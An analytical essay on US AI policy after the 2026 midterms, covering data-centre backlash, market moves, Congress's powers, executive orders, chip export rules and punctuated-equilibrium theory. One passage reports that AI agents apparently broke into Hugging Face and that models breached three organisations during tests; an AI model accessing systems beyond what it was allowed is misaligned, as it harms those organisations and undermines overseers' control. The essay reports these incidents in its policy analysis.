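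The governor's race in Texas may matter more to data-centre builders than anything in Washington. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, beat Governor Greg Abbott, who was seeking a fourth term. Abbott had by then called for a pause on new data-centre permits, but Hinojosa campaigned on a full moratorium. She also wants to end the industry's tax breaks and make developers pay the whole cost of their electricity. GLJ Research estimates that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030 (Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). Democrats also won the governorship of Georgia, where Keisha Lance Bottoms had campaigned partly on a moratorium.

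A governor's campaign promise may not lead to a halt in construction. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial, quoted in The Straits Times' *US stocks surge as US midterm results drive oil down*, expects jobs, payrolls and property tax to influence governors once they are in office, and thinks a pause is often the start of a negotiation. The election of Sarah Eckhardt as Texas comptroller, a less prominent result, could also slow projects down. According to the industry newsletter Newcomer, she will review applications for the state's main tax incentive and campaigned as a critic of subsidies to big business.

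Voters in dozens of places also decided directly on data centres. Free Press Journal cites a tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC of 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Another tracker listed 33 restrictions as passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen measures still to be counted. That makes about 45 measures, so the two trackers must differ in which measures they include as well as in when they counted.

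The measures ranged from bans and temporary moratoriums to limits on energy use and advisory votes. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) lists an outright ban on data-centre construction in Ohio, but the Ohio measures applied only to particular cities and counties.

The opposition's record of 40 wins in 41 contests exaggerates its national strength. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and half of them came from one state. National polls also show opposition, though less lopsidedly. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built nearby.

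### How much AI had to do with it

The most cited figure comes from an NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major".

Other polls suggest that AI matters little to voters. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which under 1% of voters named AI and data centres as their most important issue. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change.

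These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues "major" but name only one as the most important. Someone who cared most about prices, and blamed data centres for part of their electricity bill, could have been in NBC's 56% but not in the Times's 1%.

Neither number measures how many votes AI changed. A lifelong Democrat who calls data centres crucial would have voted for the Democrat anyway. CBS News found that most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican.

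The Conversation's article, by a group of survey researchers, comes closest to testing the link. In their August survey of 1,000 American adults, 48% of those who opposed a data centre in their community planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, and 25% for a Republican. Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres to begin with, but the researchers still found an association after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. Opposition to data centres may therefore have won the Democrats some votes. It is also possible that people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat adopted the candidate's view of data centres, and the survey measured only voting intentions, three months before the election.

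Commentators disagree less than their headlines suggest about whether AI affected how people voted. Cato says "maybe", and ranks the economy well ahead of AI. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, an AI policy newsletter much keener on regulation than Cato, agrees that this was not "the AI election", but argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the winners will decide what happens to AI whether or not it got them elected. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce AI risks, headlined the 10 November issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". That is a fair description of who won, and would be even if AI had not changed any votes.

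Democrats would probably have won the House even if AI had not been an issue. They had the usual midterm advantage, and voters were angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran. AI could have tipped a close race, most plausibly the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. Even there, nobody has separated AI's effect from that of other factors.

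Politicians' beliefs about why Husted lost may matter more for forecasting policy than the actual reason. A senator who thinks Husted lost his seat because of data centres will vote with that in mind, and Republican strategists had warned before the election that data centres could lead to such losses.

### How markets reacted

Share prices are another way to judge what the election meant for AI, because investors lose money if they misjudge it. The table gives closing figures for the three trading days after the vote. The last column is the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies.

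| Day | S&P 500 | Dow Jones | Nasdaq Composite | Chip index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 4 November | +1.6% | +3.0% | +1.4% | −3.1% |
| Thursday 5 November | −4.4% | −3.4% | −5.5% | −12.3% |
| Friday 6 November | +0.3% | −0.5% | +1.1% | +4.2% |

Most shares rose on Wednesday, but AI shares were mixed. The Business Times' *US stocks* reports that Microsoft rose 6.7% and Amazon 6.1%, while the data-centre operators Hut 8 and IREN fell 23% and 11%. Investors apparently thought that political resistance would make the largest technology companies spend less on AI, which many shareholders already wanted, and would hurt the smaller companies that depend on that spending.

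Accounts of that first day conflict. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 1.5% and Japan's Nikkei index fell more than 4%. AP's *Stocks surge, and the Dow soars 1,500 points as oil prices tumble* reports that Nvidia closed down 3.2%. RTTNews' *Dow Surges To Two-Month Closing High As Democrats Win Control Of Congress* (2026) reports that the Nikkei lost 1.4% on Wednesday. The larger Nikkei fall may come from Thursday's session, which opens in Tokyo while it is still Wednesday evening in New York.

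On Thursday the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/5/2026* (2026) links the fall to worries about moratoriums on data centres. Stocks partly recovered on Friday, but the chip index still fell about 11% over the three days.

This doesn't show how investors valued a change in AI policy, because too much else was affecting markets. Oil fell sharply on Wednesday because investors thought the result might shorten the war with Iran. Trump also appeared to accept the result, which removed the fear of a disputed election. On Thursday, shares in the chipmaker Qualcomm fell 9% after a weak forecast for its smartphone business, according to Hindustan Times' *US stocks tumble as Nasdaq, Dow, S&P 500 fall*. On Friday, a strong jobs report made a rise in interest rates more likely, according to dpa-AFX's *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Regains Ground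 But Dow Sees Further Downside*.

AI shares were also falling before the election. By one Goldman Sachs measure they had lost 15% in October, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had its worst day ever on the Thursday before the vote. Investors already expected Democrats to take the House, so prices must have reflected some of the effect beforehand. The timing also fits poorly with the election as the cause. The Democrats' victory was known by Wednesday morning, and the market rose that day. It fell on Thursday, though little about the result had changed.

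Hut 8 fell 23% on Wednesday while Microsoft rose. Cheaper oil and a calmer election cannot easily explain that split, because they should have helped nearly every company. Fear of restrictions on building is a more plausible reason, which makes the split better evidence of that fear than Thursday's crash. But share prices don't show how likely investors thought the restrictions were, as distinct from how much they expected them to cost. A 10% fall could reflect a 10% chance of ruin or the near certainty of a moderate loss.

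The election's effect on the wider market did not obviously last. On 12 November the S&P 500 stood at 7,592, slightly above its election-day close, although Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/12/2026* (2026). A week later the index had fallen six days in a row and was about 5% below its election-day close. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributes this to fears that the AI boom was over. By then the election's effect could not be separated from other influences on the market.

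### What the new Congress can do alone

The table shows what Democrats would need for the main things they might want to do once the new Congress meets in January 2027.

| Action | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Hold hearings, demand documents, issue subpoenas | A committee, or its chair |
| Stop a bill that preempts state AI laws | Leaders of one chamber who decline to schedule it |
| Reject a nominee | A majority of the Senate |
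| Refuse money for a programme | A majority in either chamber, and a willingness to risk a shutdown |
| Fund a programme, or attach conditions to its money | Both chambers, usually 60 senators, and Trump's signature |
| Overturn an agency's new rule under the Congressional Review Act | A majority in both chambers, and Trump's signature |
| Pass an AI safety law | Both chambers, 60 senators, and Trump's signature |
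| Pass any law over a veto | Up to 290 House members and 67 senators |

Democrats are well short of the numbers in the last row. Even if they won all ten of the House seats missing from WilmerHale's count, they would have 266 members, 24 too few. In the Senate, 56 seats would leave them 11 short. They could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but that would achieve little while Trump can veto the bills they pass. NPR reports that he has said he will become "Mr. Veto", but also that the two sides would probably make deals at some point.

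Spending bills are the Democrats' best chance to change policy without persuading Trump on the merits. The government needs 12 of them each year, and both sides want most of the money spent. Democrats could, for instance, hold out for a ban on using federal funds to sue states over AI laws. Trump could refuse, but then both parties would have to decide whether the ban was worth a shutdown.

Democrats, by contrast, can block preemption by doing nothing, so they don't need to bargain over it. State laws will probably continue to set the rules for AI companies, and the National Law Review advises clients not to pause their preparations for those laws in the hope of a federal override. The main uncertainty was the outgoing Congress, which returned on 9 November for a last session under Republican control. Supporters of preemption could still try, as they had before, to attach it to a must-pass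 bill, such as one to extend government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December.

People who follow AI policy disagree about whether a major law will pass. Hashim expects one in the first months of 2027 that would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act and require testing and approval of the most powerful models. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He thinks Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat, and that AI companies will oppose the law less because they expect a Democratic president in 2029. Trump might then sign it.

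Each step is plausible, but all of them have to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that Democrats had a 60% chance of agreeing on a bill, then a 60% chance of finding the Republican votes they need, and then a 60% chance of getting Trump's signature. The bill would have about a one in five chance of becoming law. So a law can be much more likely than it was before the election and still be unlikely to pass.

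Disagreements among Democrats may be the hardest part to predict. One party insider quoted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) said there is no plan, "just various tribes warring in the dark". The article describes progressives who want moratoriums and new taxes, moderates who prefer agreements with local communities, and others who would start with the disclosure rules that California and New York already have.

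Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, recalls that Congress spent about four years from 2018 questioning social media executives and collecting internal documents. It passed only one law as a result, the TikTok ban, which the government did not enforce. Newton, whose fiancé works at the AI company Anthropic, wants Congress to do better with AI. His account also shows that pressure on the platforms shifted to the courts, where juries found against them and state attorneys general won a settlement from Meta worth roughly $17 billion. A company that expects the veto and the filibuster to stop Congress from acting could be right and still lose in a state court.

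Narrower laws are more likely to pass because they already have support in both parties. The National Law Review points to children's online safety and controls on chip exports. Jones Walker adds security standards for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), because there is already a bill from one Democrat and one Republican. A serious accident or cyber attack could change the odds of other laws passing.

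In the weeks after the vote, Democrats started with the powers they could use alone. They opened an inquiry into the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, although as the minority they cannot issue subpoenas until January. Committee leaders in the House have also asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The companies can decline for now, but the committee leaders will soon be able to compel answers.

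Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, even though some were considering doing so because of opposition at home. Local officials were already reacting. Just before the results came in, commissioners in Effingham County, Georgia, postponed a vote on a new site, according to Newcomer.

### What outlasts a change of president

The executive branch's AI policies all survived the midterms. Jones Walker lists the Justice Department's task force, the rules on what AI the government may buy, and the June 2026 order on early access to new models, none of which depended on Congress. A change of president is a harder test, and there have been two recently, in 2021 and 2025.

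Tariffs on Chinese goods survived the changes of president in 2021 and 2025. Trump imposed them in 2018 and 2019 under a 1974 trade law. Biden had criticised them as a candidate, but he kept them, and in 2024 he raised the rate on Chinese electric cars to 100%. Trump left those increases in place when he returned. If either president had removed the tariffs he inherited, he would have given China something it wanted and got nothing in return, and he would have looked weak to voters in both parties.

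Restrictions on advanced chips have a similar history. Trump's first administration cut off the Chinese company Huawei, Biden extended the controls to China as a whole in October 2022, and Trump's second administration kept the basic system while dropping the AI Diffusion Rule and approving some sales. Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies also stayed in place under Trump, and Congress wrote a version of it into law in December 2025. A planner who expected in 2024 that Trump would undo all of Biden's AI policies would have been wrong about both the basic chip controls and the investment restrictions.

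Some policies lasted because few people cared about them. In December 2020, a month after losing the election, Trump ordered federal agencies to publish lists of how they used AI. Biden left the order in place, Congress made the requirement law in 2022, and agencies were still keeping the lists in 2026. Jones Walker expects the new Democratic committees to use the lists to question Trump's officials.

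The US AI Safety Institute has also outlasted the Biden administration, but under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Correctly predicting in 2024 that the institute would survive would have told an advocate little about what it would do, because a new administration can keep an office and give it a different job. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how the institute's mission has changed, and whether it still has the staff and independence to test models.

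## How policy changes under the same administration

Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2025 to the end of 2026. In that time Trump's officials went from mocking safety tests for AI models to arranging them, and they alternately loosened and tightened controls on chip exports to China. The table lists the main federal steps on AI models.

| Date | Step | What it meant for AI developers |
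|---|---|---|
| 20–23 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 and signs Order 14179 | No federal reporting duties |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs three AI orders and publishes an AI Action Plan | Faster data-centre permits, help with exports, and new terms for selling models to the government |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 against state AI laws | A promise of relief from state rules |
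| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to give the Commerce Department early access to models | Voluntary testing before release |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 | A voluntary framework for that access |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign an accord | Voluntary audits and internal controls |

### The policy of 2025

In 2025 the administration treated worries about AI safety mostly as an obstacle to growth. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick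 said its standards would no longer limit innovators.

Even then, the administration made some demands of AI companies. One of the July orders required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, as the administration understood those terms. The order applied only to companies selling to the government, but it showed that officials would put conditions on AI models when they had a political reason to.

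### The fight over state laws

Trump wanted to override state AI laws but could not get Congress to do it. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on these laws in the 2025 budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband money so that it could pass through reconciliation, then agreed a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians. Blackburn abandoned the deal almost at once, and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters who knew they had lost, including Cruz, voted with the majority.

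Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea, but in early December 2025 Scalise conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the same coalition, which ranged from Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump supporter, to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and included child-safety groups and AI safety advocates. They all objected to removing state rules without a meaningful federal standard to replace them.

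Transformer argued that the defeat made Trump look weak, and that he would be warier of the industry's advice. Days later, he signed Order 14365, which suggests that he was still willing to take the industry's side. The newsletter also predicted that the industry would have to concede more in the next round, and there was already some evidence for this. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group partly financed by OpenAI's president, had endorsed a framework that the industry would have considered too broad six months earlier.

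*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the December order, shows how little a president can do about state laws without Congress. Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a single national standard. In the meantime, he told the attorney general to set up the task force that sues states, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list could lose part of their broadband funding "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard, and the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state law. Despite these measures, a state law stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state gives in.

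Trump had also made concessions to his opponents. He asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill, but told them to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI. These exemptions address some of the objections that had helped defeat the moratorium.

He did not fully control his party in the states either. By April 2026 his officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI bills, according to Axios reporting that Platformer cites.

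### Why officials began to test models

The administration's attitude to testing changed after Anthropic built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had given about 50 companies access to a preview. The White House opposed a plan to raise the number to 120, saying that the model was a security risk and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve the government. Anthropic denied that it would run short. Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

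In May 2026 the New York Times reported that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access, with the renamed safety institute in charge of the reviews. The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, said the administration had "pulled a 180" for three reasons: Mythos had frightened national security officials, other countries were writing their own rules, and Sacks had lost his White House post in March.

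Accounts of Sacks's departure differ. The Verge says the administration pushed him out, while Platformer says only that he left for a place on a presidential advisory council. Either way, the December and June orders show that different people were now in charge. The December order gave Sacks's position, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a role in six consecutive sections. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention the position. It gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and the director of the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify.

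Mythos probably did more to bring about the June order than Sacks's departure did. The order is almost entirely about cyber attacks, and officials decide which models it covers by testing their "advanced cyber capabilities". If officials had come round to AI safety in general, they would probably have included biological weapons, as Biden did. But the public record doesn't show whether Sacks could have delayed or weakened the order if he had stayed.

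The White House invited AI executives to a signing of the order in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to Tech Policy Press. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. However, the period of government access changed substantially. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order set the period at 30 days, which gave them about four-fifths of the cut they had wanted. Anyone who had planned a product launch around the leaked draft would have allowed for up to two months more delay than they needed to under the signed order.

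Mike Masnick of Techdirt, also quoted in The Week, called Trump's plan more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's. That was a fair criticism of the formal review under discussion in May, but not of the order Trump signed. Biden required companies to report their test results. Trump's order invites them to hand over the model itself, from which the government can learn more, but developers can now refuse to provide either the model or the results.

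The September accord came after more alarming events. OpenAI concluded in July that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA reports that when officials met the companies on 3 December, the White House said the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This nearly describes what had happened in July and is the best evidence that the incidents shaped the accord.

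Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls a month later. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

Voters' anger may also have played a part, since Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms. Platformer had written in May that the backlash against data centres was setting the administration against its own supporters. The evidence for this motive is weaker, though, because the accord does nothing about electricity bills or the siting of data centres, which had angered many of those voters.

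### The dispute with Anthropic

A government that favours an industry can still act against one company in it. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to change its contract to permit "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by trying to designate the American company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

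By May 2026, one group of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another was trying to get agencies access to Mythos. Government lawyers were still defending the designation in court. Platformer, Newton's newsletter, called the government's position "nonsensical". Newton's personal tie to Anthropic is a reason to be cautious about the tone, but the facts show that two parts of an administration can have opposite policies towards one supplier. That September, Anthropic's chief executive was one of the six who signed the accord with Trump.

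The dispute had little to do with whether Trump favoured light regulation. A competitor that accepted the Pentagon's terms faced the same federal rules as Anthropic but did not risk losing its government customers. An investor in Anthropic therefore had to forecast the company's relations with the Defense Department as well as AI policy. Critics of the proposed model reviews feared that officials could use them to put similar pressure on companies, by holding back a model whose answers they considered "woke" or by demanding favours before approving a release. The voluntary June framework gives officials no legal power to do either.

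### Chip exports to China

The administration reversed itself more often on chips than on models. Most of the changes concerned Nvidia, and they went in both directions.

| Date | What Washington did | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip | Stopped sales |
| May 2025 | Announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Eased planned limits on third countries, where Chinese firms could rent chips |
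| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 | Allowed sales |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Agreed to consider licences for the more powerful H200 | Allowed sales under conditions |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of chips in other countries | Limited renting |

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fall just within the limits set under Biden. When the government suddenly required licences for it in April 2025, the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and orders it could no longer fill. Three months later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 had been part of a trade deal in which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia also agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip's sales in China.

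Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China also followed a meeting with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Trump announced the decision in December 2025. Under the new rule, which appeared on 15 January 2026, officials would judge each application to sell such a chip to China separately, rather than presume they would refuse it. Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States, and independent testers in the United States had to check each shipment. The chips also faced a 25% tariff when they entered the country for export. This gave the government a share of the money without taxing exports, which the Constitution forbids.

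After the US approved sales of the H200, Nvidia still needed Beijing's permission to deliver the chips. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and was deciding on imports case by case. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) says in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside mainland China. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express.

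Trump's officials also disagreed about these sales. Kessler pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which cites the Associated Press.

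Days later, the side that wanted restrictions won a new one. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting the rental of computing power. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Agencies do not normally attribute their rules to other parts of government. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

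Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies from China and certain other countries with computing power above 12 million points on the government's measure of chip performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. The new rule also requires a licence to export certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil for any use, unless the customer is American-owned.

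The November rule also repealed the Diffusion Rule. Commerce had announced the repeal in May 2025 but had only begun the process. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted at the time that officials had promised a replacement without saying when it would come or what it would contain. The November rule came 18 months later. A Malaysian company that began building for Chinese customers in the meantime would have done so under one of the looser regimes of recent years. It would then have had 90 days from 19 November 2026, when the rule took effect, to get a licence to keep serving them, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

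This rule could change too. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, so WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

Trump seemed less keen on restrictions than Bessent. He met Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and according to HeadTopics he had put off tougher limits before the trip, telling reporters that you don't "want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. One economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks Chinese officials now see the president as their "best option" because they know his administration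 is divided. China also has leverage, including its exports of gallium and other critical minerals.

Nvidia had already said on 17 November that it was no longer sending any licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. It gave no reason, though it had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Huang had lost his job as chief executive the week before, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that American authorities are investigating a woman close to him over possible spying for China and chip smuggling. The newspaper also says that Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump had helped to win approval for the H200. If so, Nvidia lost an important part of its influence in Washington with his departure.

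As of early December 2026, Nvidia had permission to sell China a chip it was no longer shipping, while new rules limited what Chinese companies could rent abroad. Sacks's departure does not explain this sequence well. He had argued for looser chip controls, and Platformer predicted in May that tighter ones would follow his exit. Tighter controls did follow, but only after the Commerce Department had kept approving sales for six more months.

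### Texas

State governments can also change course without an election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas since 2015, spent years inviting data centres to the state. In November 2025 he appeared with Google's chief executive to announce that the company would invest $40 billion there. In August 2026 he halted grid approvals for new data centres.

Abbott had practical reasons to hesitate. By late 2025, large electricity users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid, whose record peak demand was about 85 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built, since developers often apply in several places when they plan to build in only one, but grid planners cannot easily tell which. Abbott had already signed a law in June 2025 that lets the grid operator cut power to new large users in an emergency.

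The backlog was already enormous when the governor welcomed Google, so it cannot fully explain why he acted nine months later. Electoral pressure seems likelier to explain the timing, because by August 2026 he was less than three months from an election against Hinojosa, who was campaigning for a moratorium. A builder who watched only the polls for governor would have prepared for a moratorium under Hinojosa, but not for a restriction from the incumbent before the election.

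### Did the aims change, or only the methods?

Several lawyers who advise companies on AI policy think the administration has been more consistent than these reversals suggest. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says the June order "maintains" a preference for voluntary cooperation over mandatory rules. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) says it reinforces the administration's view that too much regulation stifles innovation. But McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) calls the same order "a notable evolution".

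There is good evidence that the administration's policy has been consistent. Trump wrote in the June 2026 order that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and he ruled out using the order to create a licensing system. When the accord was signed in September, Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The administration also continued its campaign against state laws. Its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the June order on the same page as a plan whose first pillar is "Accelerating Innovation".

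If the constant policy was to avoid new legal duties for American companies that develop AI models, it lasted until at least December 2026. Someone who understood this in January 2026 could have predicted that the June framework and the September accord would be voluntary. They probably wouldn't have predicted that the government would test models before release, since Trump had cancelled Biden's version and his officials had ridiculed the idea.

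The administration's policy is harder to read as consistent outside the regulation of models. The November chip rule imposes binding duties on American exporters and covers data centres that American companies run abroad. The attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk also involved compulsion, and it punished a developer for the limits it put on its own product.

Officials can also describe an aim so broadly that no policy could contradict it. Trump gave "global AI dominance" as a goal in both the December order against state laws and the June order on testing. Officials can use the same goal to justify H200 sales, as a way to keep China dependent on American technology, or to justify restricting them, as a way to keep China behind. Kessler argued in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The goal may well be sincere and permanent, but Nvidia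 could not have used it in 2025 to predict whether it would be able to sell its chips in 2026.

For AI developers, the difference between voluntary and mandatory rules is the most stable part of the record, but it may matter less over time. Arnold & Porter warns that voluntary commitments like those in the accord can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. If such a company's model caused harm, a plaintiff could point to the audits its competitors had agreed to and ask why the company had none.

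## Why transformative technologies make policy move in jumps

Trump's officials spent more than a year dismissing safety tests for AI models, then arranged them within weeks. Public policy often changes little for long periods and then changes a lot at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), borrowing the term from palaeontologists who thought most species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

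### How pressure builds up

Baumgartner and Jones start from the fact that people in government can pay attention to only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, typically a congressional committee, an agency and the industry it oversees. The members of each group mostly agree, so they change policy a little at a time, and critics struggle to be heard.

Legislators could adjust policy each year as circumstances change, but they are busy with other things, so the policy fits the world less and less well. Eventually an accident, a price rise or a campaign gets their attention. New people join the argument and describe the issue differently, for instance by talking about the dangers of nuclear power instead of its cheap electricity. Critics who have lost in one committee try another, or go to a court or a state government. Each success brings more attention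 and more allies, so policy can move a long way in a few years. Then attention shifts elsewhere and policy becomes stable again.

The filibuster and the veto make policy more likely to move in jumps because they block small corrections. By the time supporters of change have enough votes to overcome these obstacles, the policy may be so out of date that they want a large correction.

If officials responded steadily to a stream of unrelated news, yearly changes in policy would roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Baumgartner and Jones expected a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones and a handful of enormous ones. Researchers test for this with kurtosis, which compares the average fourth power of each change's distance from the mean with the square of the variance:

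K = mean[(x − x̄)⁴] / (mean[(x − x̄)²])²

The fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight. Suppose a budget rises by 2% in 49 years out of 100, falls by 2% in another 49, rises by 40% once and falls by 40% once. The kurtosis of these changes is about 40, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. In a normal distribution with the same variance, only about a quarter of the years would be within 2% of no change, and a 40% change would practically never happen. Because one extreme year can dominate the result, many researchers prefer L-kurtosis, a related measure that is more reliable in small samples and is about 0.12 for a normal distribution.

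Budgets are useful for testing whether policy moves in jumps because governments put a number on every programme every year. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found mostly tiny changes and a few huge ones in several Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. Baumgartner and other co-authors (2009) compared institutions within the same country and found that this pattern, measured by kurtosis, was stronger where decisions were harder to reach. This supports the idea that obstacles to action hold back change, which then comes in large jumps.

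The 2009 budget study also concluded that the changes followed a power law, in which the frequency of a change falls as a fixed power of its size. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom worked on that study, warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the plots researchers commonly use to spot power laws can mislead. Their warning concerns the exact shape of the distribution. Even if budget changes don't follow a power law, extreme ones can still be far more common than under a bell curve.

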